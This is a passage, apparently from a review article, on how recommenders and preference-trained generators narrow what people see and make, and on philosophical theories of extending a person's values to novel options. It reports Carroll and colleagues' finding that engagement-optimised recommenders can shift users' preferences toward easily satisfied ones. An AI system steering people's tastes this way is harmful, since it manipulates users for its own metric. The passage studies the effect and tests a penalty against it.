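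Another of their tests changed how the platform ranked videos. Instead of ranking them by a single predicted score, the new system gave each video a range of likely scores, drew one at random from that range and ranked the videos by the draws. After six weeks, the number of topics to which users responded positively was 1.25% higher. An assistant could rank covers the same way. If cover A had a predicted score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and cover B had 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0, B would rank above A about 31% of the time, so the assistant would sometimes learn whether its prediction for B was too low.

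The draws would still not favour the paper cover if the model's description of an image left out cast shadows.

More recent experiments suggest that how a system presents something unfamiliar also matters. In *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest new artists to YouTube Music users and write a reason for each suggestion. In a two-week randomised test, engagement with the discovery shelf rose by 22.43% and a measure of discovery rose by 8.07%. When the researchers removed each part separately, most of the gain in engagement disappeared without the written reasons, but engagement hardly changed without the new suggestions. Removing either part reduced discovery.

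An illustrator might likewise reject a paper cover at first glance, then consider it seriously after reading a sentence about how the shadows suit the poems. But her willingness to try it is weak evidence that the explanation identified what she values, since a persuasive sentence could have the same effect even if it didn't.

*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports a 21-day randomised test in which a new source of suggestions increased streams of unfamiliar shows outside people's habits by 14.3%, with no fall in satisfaction. However, new suggestions reach users only if the ranking model places them high enough. In a live test on a video platform, *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) found that items chosen to explore new interests reached users 40.91% less often than items based on known ones.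 The same problem could arise with an image generator if it produced the paper cover and a reward model trained on crime novels ranked it last.

Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, try to choose unfamiliar items that people will want to know more about. They score an item by how far it is from what a person knows, how much the person knows about similar items, and how large a gap the person is used to. If two films are equally far from someone's usual taste, the one similar to a few films they know should arouse more curiosity. In a controlled experiment on an Asian video platform, recommendations based partly on this score increased clicks, views and viewing time, with larger gains for people with longer viewing histories. On this theory, cut paper would interest the illustrator more if she already knew something about pop-up books.

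Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarizing with Music*, combined a survey of Deezer users with their listening records. Users tended to start a new genre with popular tracks that were not very typical of it, then move towards more typical and less popular ones. This is a correlation, and the popular tracks may have been easier to find. Still, it suggests that an assistant could introduce a new technique in stages, perhaps with a drawn shadow before a cover made entirely of paper.

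### When the system changes what people want

The illustrator's taste stayed fixed in the simulation while the assistant's estimate of it drifted. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the taste changes too. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because there is more material to match them. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period can therefore score better by moving people towards those preferences, even if nobody designed it to do so.

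Their method estimates the change before anyone deploys the system. A neural network learns from past records how people's choices develop after they see different selections. The researchers then simulate a new recommender one step at a time. The recommender offers a selection, the network predicts a choice, and that choice becomes part of the history for the next step.

To decide whether a change is worrying, they compare it with a "safe" change, such as the one that would follow if people saw random selections. The difference is

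$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi} - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ describes the item the person chooses at step $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is their preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences they would have had under the safe change. Suppose the illustrator comes to value the flat covers she picks at 0.9. If she had seen a random mixture, she would have valued the same covers at 0.4. That step adds 0.5 to $D$.

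In simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove people's preferences towards a single point. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, so short-sightedness does not guarantee safety. Adding a penalty for unsafe changes in preference reduced this effect while still producing engagement. The learned model predicted changes in preference almost as well as the simulation's true rules did.

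All of these people were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. The random baseline is also a poor fit for people who make things. If the assistant suggested tearing paper and the illustrator developed a new way of working from that suggestion, the method could flag the change as unsafe because random pictures would not have led her to it.

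Real changes of taste can be abrupt, too. Marey, Laclau and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning*, examined 2,000 Deezer users over 17 months and found that a significant share of the change in their listening came from genres appearing or disappearing. The data don't show whether recommendations caused this.

### Why one score concentrates what a generator makes

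A recommender can only choose among existing things, so its catalogue puts some limit on the damage. Training a generator on a reward model changes what it makes in the first place. The training usually rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original generator. If training works perfectly, the result is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is how often the original generator made image $y$, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is the price of departing from the original.

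Suppose the original generator makes glossy and grainy covers equally often, and people choose the glossy one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives a score gap of about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained generator makes 60% glossy covers, which matches the choices. With $\beta = 0.1$, it makes 98% glossy covers. If grainy covers score 0, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the average score from 0.24 to 0.40, so training looks successful, but grainy covers have almost disappeared even though people chose them 40% of the time.

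The concentration could occur even if the raters in this example were perfectly accurate, because it comes from treating a small difference in average preference as a reason to produce the winner nearly every time. Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in FLUX, where training cut the range of styles the model could cover by about three quarters. A personalised reward model would not solve this by itself. It would give the illustrator and her editor different covers, but each might still get the same kind every day.

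Raters' liking for familiar things makes the problem worse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who rate text tend to prefer what is typical, even when it is no better. Suppose a score includes a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ for being typical. Between two equally good options, the trained generator then follows

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

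If 60% of the original generator's covers are glossy, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 3 and the share rises to 77%, even though nobody thinks glossy covers are better.

A rater may also see a glossy look only once, so the scores may not reflect how bored an illustrator gets when seeing it forty times in a week.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that different language models also produce similar answers to open-ended requests. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, the larger describing time as a river and the smaller as a weaver. These models are older than the best ones of late 2026. Models also learn from much of the same text, so the result doesn't show that preference training caused the similarity. Still, a writer who keeps getting similar ideas from one company's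 assistant may not get different ones by switching to another's.

### Remixing in AI art competitions

Each daily "remix party" on the image platform Artbreeder starts from one image, and participants combine or alter any picture already entered. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, analysed 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. They called an image novel if a statistical model trained on half of the parties gave it a low probability, and measured the results on the other half.

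Images became slightly less novel as a party went on, and the researchers describe a drift towards common themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. The evidence about chains of remixes is weaker than their summary suggests. The estimated effect of each image's distance from the first picture was −0.003, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.003, so it could easily be zero. Their estimates show complexity rising slightly with chain length and falling with time, although they write that images became simpler as chains grew longer.

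An image one standard deviation more novel received about 4% more likes, other things being equal. It was also about 1% less likely to inspire remixes, although the model explained only 9% of the variation in remixing. A system trained on likes would therefore learn to favour novelty slightly, while one trained on remixes would learn to avoid it slightly. Neither signal fully records taste. For example, an artist may admire a strange picture but remix a simpler one because it is easier to change.

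However, images that differed more from the pictures they were made from got slightly fewer likes but more remixes. An image can differ greatly from its source without being unusual on the platform, so people may have liked rare images but preferred to remix ones that had changed a lot from their source.

Images tended to be more novel when their parents were more novel or differed more from each other. But images with more parents tended to be less novel, perhaps because blending many pictures produces something average. These are all associations in observational data. Participants were also told to keep some aspect of the original, which would have reduced novelty with any generator.

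### What happens to makers' own ideas

When people use AI, their output can become more similar without their own ideas narrowing. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before.

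Suggested ideas can have a wider effect than suggested sentences. In a randomised experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), some people received story ideas from a language model before writing a very short story. Readers judged these stories more creative and enjoyable on average, so each writer had a reason to accept the help, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

The effect may last after the help stops, but this is less certain. *When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024) followed 61 college students through a week of creative tasks and tested them again about a month later. ChatGPT improved their performance while they had it. When they lost access, the improvement disappeared, but their ideas remained more alike. This is direct evidence of a lasting effect, but it comes from a small group doing assigned tasks.

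A larger experiment found the opposite effect on variety. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects after showing them ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from AI. Seeing many AI ideas increased the variety of ideas across the group but did not make individual ideas more creative. The AI ideas may have added possibilities that the earlier participants had missed. A single popular assistant giving everyone the same idea would probably have a different effect from a mixed list.

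These experiments mostly compare people with one another. An illustrator might care more about whether her next ten covers are more varied than her last ten, or whether she can still come up with ideas without the assistant. Short tasks with students and online volunteers can't answer those questions for someone with years of practice and her own style.

### Adding variety back

The simplest remedy is to reserve some space for things the model would not choose. In round 5 of the simulation, the assistant could have shown the illustrator 190 flat covers and 10 textured ones. If she approved 9 of the 10, that would be good evidence that her taste had changed, since it would happen only about 1% of the time if she still liked half of them. If she had come to approve only 20% of textured covers, the quota would result in about three fewer approvals per round. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold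 Start Problem* gives some reason to think the loss can be small. In this 2025 live experiment, a new exploration system widened the range of recommendable items with fewer exploratory showings, and users were more satisfied with their recommendations.

Developers can also build variety into preference training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) has a model write several responses and sorts them into good and poor. Training then favours the most unusual good responses over the most common poor ones. The resulting model generated descriptions of people with 45.6% more varied attributes, at similar quality. In the example with glossy and grainy covers, raising $\beta$ would also bring back variety, but lower the average score.

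A user can get some of the benefit without retraining the model. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. It works because the model can still produce less typical answers that it would rarely give first. The illustrator then has more options to read through, and the additional ones are useful only if some of them are good.

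Most measures of variety leave that question open. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a control that let users ask for less familiar films. It lowered the similarity within a list of ten from 0.34 to 0.26, but only 2% of users had a film in their list that they were known to have rated highly, compared with 80% for ordinary collaborative filtering. The test was harsh, since a film the user would love but had never rated counted as a miss. The system did almost as badly with exploration switched off, so exploration was not the main reason for the low figure. Bianchi also used a language model to play the part of users choosing between lists. Among simulated users with long histories, 72.7% preferred the more varied lists of five films. With short histories and lists of ten, the figure was 37.7%.

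In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) gave 22 real people a similar control, which let them switch between personalised film recommendations and a more varied mix over 53 days. They clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the varied ones. Participants chose when to use each setting, so the difference may reflect their mood at the time. It could also easily be due to chance, since the study collected only 1,867 recommendations and a gap of 3.3 points would not be unusual if these were split evenly between the settings. If anything, the small gap suggests that people were willing to use much of the added variety.

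Clicking on a film is still very different from deciding to develop an idea as a maker. Mixing more varied proposals with an assistant's usual ones, without labels, would show which ones illustrators develop and whether the assistant varies the right things. Fifty covers in different colours and typefaces can score well for variety even if all of them are flat. If the measure treats cut paper and a drawing of it as nearly identical, using it to filter out near-duplicates would remove the paper cover.

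## Theories of extending a person's values to options without precedent

The usual way to check a preference model is to compare its predictions with the person's verdicts. The illustrator hasn't judged the paper cover yet, and her first reaction might not be a good standard, since she could be tired, mistaken about how it will print, or swayed by whoever presented it. Before asking how accurately an assistant could extend her values to the cover, we need to know what would make an extension correct. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have given several answers, and they disagree about whether a correct extension exists before she decides.

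### What she would want if she knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. The illustrator could easily make the same kind of mistake by approving the paper cover on a bright screen without knowing that the publisher's dull card will hide the shadows.

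Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish to be. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's extrapolated volition. The full proposal was a goal for a superintelligent AI, which would extrapolate everyone's wishes together and act where they agreed, but a book cover requires only extrapolating one person's wishes.

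Yudkowsky names three problems an extrapolation can have. Spread means that the result is unpredictable. For example, after a month of sketching, the illustrator might want either the paper cover or an embroidered one, depending on how the month went. Muddle means that her wishes conflict, for example if she would want the paper cover only as long as the publisher refused it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her now. After ten years of working with paper, she might want a cover that would baffle her today.

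As a predicted version of a person grows more distant from who they are now, its preferences lose more force as recommendations than as warnings. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying it. Similarly, if a distant version of the illustrator would love torn paper, she has a reason to keep the torn draft but hardly a reason to print it.

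A difficulty for this approach is that learning can give people new aims as well as better ways to reach old ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge board in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, could end up empty. Teaching the hunter everything the scientist knows might produce someone with the scientist's interests, but it isn't obvious that the hunter wanted those things all along.

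In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) assumes that people are too messy to have a fixed list of values that an idealisation could leave alone while improving everything else. On this kind of theory, a person's values are whatever the idealisation produces, so its defenders need another way to tell a good idealisation from brainwashing. For example, suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists, and would do the same to a particular altruist. The theory's defenders would have to decide whether the altruist's ideal self reads the novel.

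There are three obvious ways to choose a procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each:

- The procedure could simply give people full information. But the order in which they learn things might affect what they end up wanting, and facts alone may not resolve a conflict between two desires.
- It could be whichever procedure they favour now. But they may be torn about that as well, or favour a bad one.
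- It could be the procedure they would favour once idealised. This is circular, and a bad procedure could easily pass the test, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

A defender can hope that different procedures give similar results. Carlsmith agrees that they might rule out many options, since hardly any of a person's plausible ideal selves would want to spend life eating bricks. Suppose the assistant could simulate ten well-informed versions of the illustrator, who study papercraft, embroidery and typography in different orders. All ten reject a stock photograph of a sunset, six choose the paper cover and four choose an embroidered one. The photograph is then wrong for her by any reasonable standard. The preference for paper over embroidery is much less conclusive, because ten versions with different starting points might have favored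 the embroidered cover.

Carlsmith concludes that a person can treat such imagined selves as advisers, but has to choose which of them to follow, and that this choice partly creates who she is. A choice made without a standard may seem arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits to having no complete answer to this worry, but expects such choices to differ from picking one of two identical things, because the person isn't indifferent. Yudkowsky's view is closer to this than it first appears. He thought it unlikely that there was one grand theory of what to care about for everyone to discover, and expected people to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

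### When the parts of a concept separate

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from the concepts in which people express their values. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain all occurred together. Then surgeons learned to restart hearts, and a police AI using the old definition would have arrested them for causing deaths. Franklin and colleagues call this breakdown model splintering. Their remedy is to extend the concept while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as the definition based on brain death does. They call the remedy value extrapolation when someone's values depend on the concept.

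"Handmade" is starting to come apart in the same way. Suppose the illustrator has always preferred handmade lettering. In everything she has judged, such lettering had an uneven line, someone drew it by hand, and a person chose every mark. A machine that can imitate any mark separates these features:

| Lettering | Uneven line | Drawn by hand | A person chose each mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own brush lettering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
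| A machine's imitation of it, made from a prompt | Yes | No | No |
| A plotter repeating her recorded brushstrokes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An assistant's tracing of the machine's imitation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lettering she draws so neatly that it looks typeset | No | Yes | Yes |

The first four could look identical in print. Her past choices don't show which of them she would count as handmade in the sense she cares about, for the same reason that they don't determine how much weight to give cast shadows. She may never have needed to decide which ones count.

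Armstrong's approach is to notice that the features have separated, list the possible meanings, and then choose one or find a compromise. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he explains how new examples help with the list. Suppose a program learns from pictures of a 0 above a 0, labelled "zero", and a 1 above a 1, labelled "one". It could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or a single curve of either. If it is then given unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1, there is reason to separate the top digit from the bottom one. Likewise, for "handmade", the plotter separates the movement of a hand from the choice of a mark.

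One possible compromise is to add the logarithms of an option's scores under the different meanings. Suppose one design scores 9 for its handmade look and 1 for human involvement, while another scores 4 for both. Adding the scores favours the first design, 10 to 8. Adding their natural logarithms favours the second, 2.77 to 2.20, because a very low score on either meaning reduces the total more. Armstrong offers this as an example to build on, not a complete method.

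Armstrong does not think human values have a true essence for an extension to match. Some concepts have one clear successor, and others have several. The old idea of temperature, for instance, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warmth feels. He counts the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension, although it went against what the writers intended. But the people who now judge it a success grew up with the extended concept, so their approval can't show that this was the only correct extension.

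The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that new features appear all the time. Past behaviour can't rule out that a person who has always wanted a high bank balance will want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and no compromise can satisfy both wishes. Armstrong replies that we should ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them, because a real preference of that kind should leave some trace in behaviour. This is sensible for bank balances, since hardly anyone cares about the length of a blockchain, but it helps less with shadows, which an illustrator might well care about.

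In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong also grants that people's judgements of strange new cases may depend on which analogies they think of first. The illustrator might love the paper cover if it first reminds her of a stage set, but dislike it if it first reminds her of a greetings card. Armstrong calls values like these under-defined but not undefined. The illustrator can still rule out some answers as silly, even if more than one sensible answer remains.

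### A simpler pattern behind the choices

Simplicity might help to choose between the remaining answers. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) distinguishes three ways of generalising from examples. Interpolation estimates cases between the examples, extrapolation goes beyond them in directions in which they already vary, and hyperpolation goes in a direction in which they don't vary at all. Predicting the value of the paper cover requires hyperpolation, because none of the covers the illustrator judged had shadows.

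Ord accepts that infinitely many answers will fit the examples and that there is no canonical way to choose one. Sometimes, though, the examples contain a clue. Suppose scientists find that some measurements along a line follow

$$f(x) = \cos\left(\sqrt{x^2 + 400}\right)$$

The 400 looks arbitrary. But if the line is a slice through a surface at $y = 20$, the surface could be

$$f(x, y) = \cos\left(\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}\right)$$

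which is a pattern of circular ripples with no arbitrary number in it. The whole surface is simpler than the slice, and that is a reason to expect ripples where nobody has measured.

A record of someone's taste might contain a similar clue. Suppose the illustrator has rejected printed wood grain, fake leather and imitation gold foil, but liked lettering where the ink had bled into the paper. A dislike of surfaces that imitate another material could explain all four choices. This preference seems relevant to the paper cover, but it could count for or against it. The shadows are real shadows on real paper, yet the reader will hold a flat print that appears to have depth. So the simpler rule needs extending too. People's tastes also come from many unrelated experiences, so simplicity is a less reliable guide to them than to ripples.

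### Keeping options open for a later taste

An illustrator who doesn't know what she will want can still decide reasonably which options to keep available. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose the illustrator is booking Friday's dinner on Monday. She thinks there is a 60% chance she will want fish and a 40% chance she will want curry. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4.

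| Restaurant's menu | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fish only | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 |
| Curry only | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 |
| Both | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 |

In general, the value of a menu $M$ is

$$V(M) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

where $p_s$ is the chance that she will have taste $s$, and $u_s(x)$ is what item $x$ would then be worth to her. If she already knew that she would want fish, adding curry would be worth nothing. Kreps proved a result in the opposite direction. If someone's choices between menus meet certain conditions, including that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one inside it, then the person behaves as if uncertain about future tastes.

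On this account, the illustrator can have good reason to keep both the paper cover and a flat one in progress without knowing which she will prefer. But we can't tell from this decision both how likely she is to prefer each cover and how strongly. Adding curry to the fish menu raises its value by 2.4 because it gives her a 40% chance of gaining 6. A 20% chance of gaining 12 would also add 2.4, so we can't tell from her choice of restaurant whether she expects a likely mild craving or an unlikely strong one. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard versions of the theory can't separate beliefs about future tastes from the tastes themselves. His version separates them by letting the choice of menu depend on observable circumstances.

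Economists later connected the theory to events that a person can't foresee in detail. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, builds on Kreps's 1992 reinterpretation of the theory in these terms. Nehring (1999) also treats a preference for flexibility as a response to unforeseen contingencies that a person expects in general terms. For example, someone can leave a week free in their schedule without knowing what they will use it for.

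Ahn and Sarver compare the menus people choose with what they later pick from them. Their theory covers people who correctly anticipate their future choices and people who completely overlook some of the tastes they will have when they choose. The illustrator would have been in the second group before the paper tore, because on Monday she would have paid nothing to keep a damaged sheet, but on Thursday she chose one.

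The theory also treats whatever she prefers later as the standard, which she might not want. If she expects to be tired on Friday and approve the safe flat cover, she may want to delete that option now. *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, presents a theory of such cases, in which a smaller menu can be better. This doesn't contradict Kreps's theorem, which applies only to people who never prefer the smaller menu. But the theorem doesn't settle whether her judgement is better when she is tired on Friday or rested on Monday.

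### Possibilities she had not considered

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine how someone should reason after awareness growth, their term for becoming aware of a new possibility. Suppose the illustrator thinks there is a 60% chance that she will choose a landscape photograph for the poetry cover and a 40% chance that she will choose a drawing. Then she thinks of cut paper and gives it a 50% chance. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed keeping the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same proportions, so the photograph would fall to 30% and the drawing to 20%.

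Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule is sometimes reasonable but not always rationally required, because a new possibility can change how the old ones look. Thinking about cut paper might make her realise that she wants real light on real objects, which only the photograph offers of her two original options. She might then reasonably move to 40% for the photograph and 10% for the drawing. McFadden's formula relied on the same kind of assumption as this rule in the case of car and bus passengers.

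People can also expect to think of something new without knowing what it will be. If three of the illustrator's last ten covers used an idea she didn't have in the first week, she could estimate about a 30% chance that her next cover will use one she hasn't thought of yet. This helps her decide how much time to leave for new ideas, but she can't say how much she would like an idea she can't describe. Her best guide is how much she liked the earlier ones, and the next may not resemble them.

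### Experiences that change what a person values

Thinking of working with cut paper changes a person less than spending a year doing it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people what no description could, and some also change what they care about most. Tasting durian for the first time teaches a person what it tastes like, while having a child usually also changes what the person cares about most. People deciding whether to become parents can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, so Paul thinks they can't choose rationally by imagining how much they would value it.

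One objection to Paul is that people who can't imagine an outcome could rely on the experience of others. If 70% of illustrators who took up paper were glad they did, an illustrator considering it could use that figure as she would for any other risk. Paul replies that this replaces a person's own view of their future with a statistic about other people. That may be a fair description of the loss, but using the statistic may still be wise.

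A change in values is harder to handle. Suppose the illustrator now values a year of paper at 4 and a year of flat work at 7. If she took up paper, she would come to value that year at 9. If she stayed with flat work, she would still value it at 7. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people give some weight to both their present and future values. With equal weights, flat work scores 7 and paper scores 6.5. Paper scores higher if her future values get more than 60% of the weight. The scores don't determine what the weights should be, and comparing the options this way requires her present and future scores to be on the same scale.

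Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience because they want to discover what it is like and who they will become. This could be a good reason for the illustrator to spend a year on paper. It is less relevant to one cover, since she would learn a lot from making a rough version in an afternoon, and doing so probably wouldn't transform her.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard writes about people who are trying to change. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although it still bores her. The student might promise herself chocolate for staying awake. The chocolate appeals to her as she is now, but she uses it to reach a value that she only partly understands. Callard calls this kind of reason for acting proleptic, meaning that the student acts on it in anticipation of the person she is trying to become.

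This gives a different account of what would make an extension correct. If the illustrator dislikes cut paper today but is working to appreciate it, her dislike doesn't settle the matter even by her own standards, because she thinks her present taste needs correcting. An assistant that hid cut paper because she kept rating it poorly would misunderstand what she was doing.

A critic could point out that people can train themselves to like almost anything, including things not worth liking. Callard's answer depends on treating aspiration as a way of learning about value, which means that the student can be wrong about whether there is something to appreciate. So acquiring a taste doesn't prove that the taste is correct. This account may be easier to accept for classical music, where teachers and other listeners can help the student hear what she is missing, than for a kind of cover that nobody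 has made before.

### Options on a par

The illustrator may understand her options well and still find neither better, even after finishing both the paper cover and the embroidered one. If the two were equal, a small improvement to one would make that one better. But when she improves the spacing of the embroidered title, neither cover seems better. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options can be on a par, which means that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal.

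Chang argues that such options can still be compared, using an example about creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. In a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last and ending with Michelangelo, it seems implausible that one small step could make the comparison with Mozart impossible. Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable too, even if neither was more creative. The philosopher John Broome suggests instead that "better" is vague, so there may be no definite answer in such cases. On either view, an ordinary reward model would misrepresent these cases, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. If the covers started with equal scores and the new spacing added 0.1, the model would treat the embroidered cover as better.

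Chang's account of what to do next is closer to that of Carlsmith, who drew on her work. She argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them and so create a new reason. The illustrator might commit to the paper cover and become someone who works with paper. Chang says a commitment can do this only when the other reasons leave the options on a par, in reply to the objection that people could otherwise make any choice right by committing to it. For example, the illustrator couldn't make the sunset photograph a good cover by committing to it.

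### Whether there is an answer before she decides

The theories give different answers about the paper cover:

| Theory | What would make it right for her | Whether that is settled before she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | She would want it if better informed and more like the person she wishes to be | Yes, where the extrapolations agree |
| Idealised selves as advisers | She follows a version of herself who wants it | Only in part, because she chooses whom to follow |
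| Concept extension | It preserves enough of what she valued before | Sometimes, though several answers may be acceptable |
| Preference for flexibility | She prefers it when the time comes to choose | Not necessarily, but she can plan for several tastes |
| Transformative experience | She values what it turns out to be like | Perhaps, but she can't know it beforehand |
| Aspiration | It has a value that she is learning to appreciate | Yes, though she may not fully grasp it yet |
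| Commitment between options on a par | She commits to it | No |

Steele and Stefánsson aren't in the table because their subject is how she should revise her expectations, not what would make the cover right.

Several of these theories could be true of the same job. How the shadows will print is a simple fact the illustrator doesn't know yet, and Yudkowsky's account fits that well. She may also have a standing dislike of sunset photographs, which would count under nearly any theory. Her choice between paper and embroidery is the most likely of the three to settle what is right for her, as Chang and Carlsmith suggest a decision can, but only if more information wouldn't settle it first. Someone who has looked at the covers for five minutes could easily think the two are on a par when that person just doesn't know enough to tell which is better.

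Even then, her decision might be predictable. Suppose the assistant correctly gives a 90% chance that she will choose paper. On Yudkowsky's account, this is good evidence of what she already wants, provided she would be choosing with a clear view of the facts. On Chang's account, the forecast could be just as accurate while paper and embroidery were still on a par for her, much as someone can foresee a promise before it is made. Committing to paper gives her a new reason to prefer it, and her choice then becomes evidence about her next cover.

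## What an assistant should do with an option unlike any the person has judged

Suppose the assistant comes up with the paper cover before the illustrator does. It can't be sure she will want it, and she may not know either. It could send a finished version to the publisher in her name, ask her whether she likes the idea, show her a rough draft she can throw away, or say nothing and let her find her own idea. The best choice depends on how likely she is to want the cover, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether she can judge the idea before she sees it.

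### Four policies compared

Say there is a 60% chance she would like the cover. If the assistant sends it off and she likes it, she gains 10. If she doesn't, she loses 20, because she has to withdraw it and explain herself to the publisher. She loses 1 in time and attention if she answers a question, and 2 if she looks at a draft she dislikes.

| Policy | If she can judge a description | If she has to see the cover first |
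|---|---|---|
| Act on the prediction | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 | −2 |
| Ask, then act only on a yes | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | −1 |
| Show a reversible draft | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Leave the choice to her | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth −1 in the last column because she can only reply that she doesn't know. The question takes up her time, and the assistant still has no good reason to act.

Most makers are probably somewhere between the two columns. If a maker's answer to a description matches her later verdict 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 − 1 = 2.2. If it matches less than about 64% of the time, the value of asking is negative.

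The difference between 5 for asking and 5.2 for a draft is too small to matter, and it reverses for options she will probably dislike. With a 30% chance of success, asking is worth 2, provided she can answer, and a draft is worth 1.6. The stronger argument for drafts is that the 60% estimate may be badly wrong, and a draft can never lose more than 2. Two formulas that fitted her record equally well gave the paper cover a 73% and a 2% chance of beating a flat rival. If those were her chances of liking it, acting would be worth 1.9 at 73% and −19.4 at 2%, while a draft would be worth 6.8 and −1.8.

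This depends on drafts being quick to make. A computer rendering of cut paper takes seconds but may not show how the shadows will print, and a real paper model could take the illustrator an afternoon. She also needs to be able to undo part of a draft. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 systems that build and revise things in steps, points out that changing one object is harder in a bitmap than in a file that stores objects separately. If the assistant gives her a single flat picture, she can't easily keep the lettering and drop the shadows.

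The value of 0 for leaving the choice to her may also be too low. Fourati and colleagues list learning and personal growth among the reasons people might take part in work that an AI could do alone. If finding her own idea is worth 6 to her, leaving the choice to her is the best option in the table. A value that high seems more likely for a student building a portfolio than for an illustrator with a deadline on Friday.

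### Helping someone who is still finding out what she likes

A draft can teach the illustrator about her own taste as well as test the assistant's prediction. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help a person who is still learning what they like. It uses a standard model of learning by trial, in which a person faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. In each round, the person asks for a machine, and the assistant plays that one or a different one. Only the person sees the payout.

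The measure of failure is regret, the total payout lost by not always playing the best machine:

$$\bar R(t) = \sum_k (\mu^* - \mu_k)\, T_k(t)$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best machine's average payout, $\mu_k$ is machine $k$'s average, and $T_k(t)$ is how often the pair have played machine $k$ by round $t$. If the best machine pays 0.8 on average and the pair play a 0.5 machine ten times, the regret is 3.

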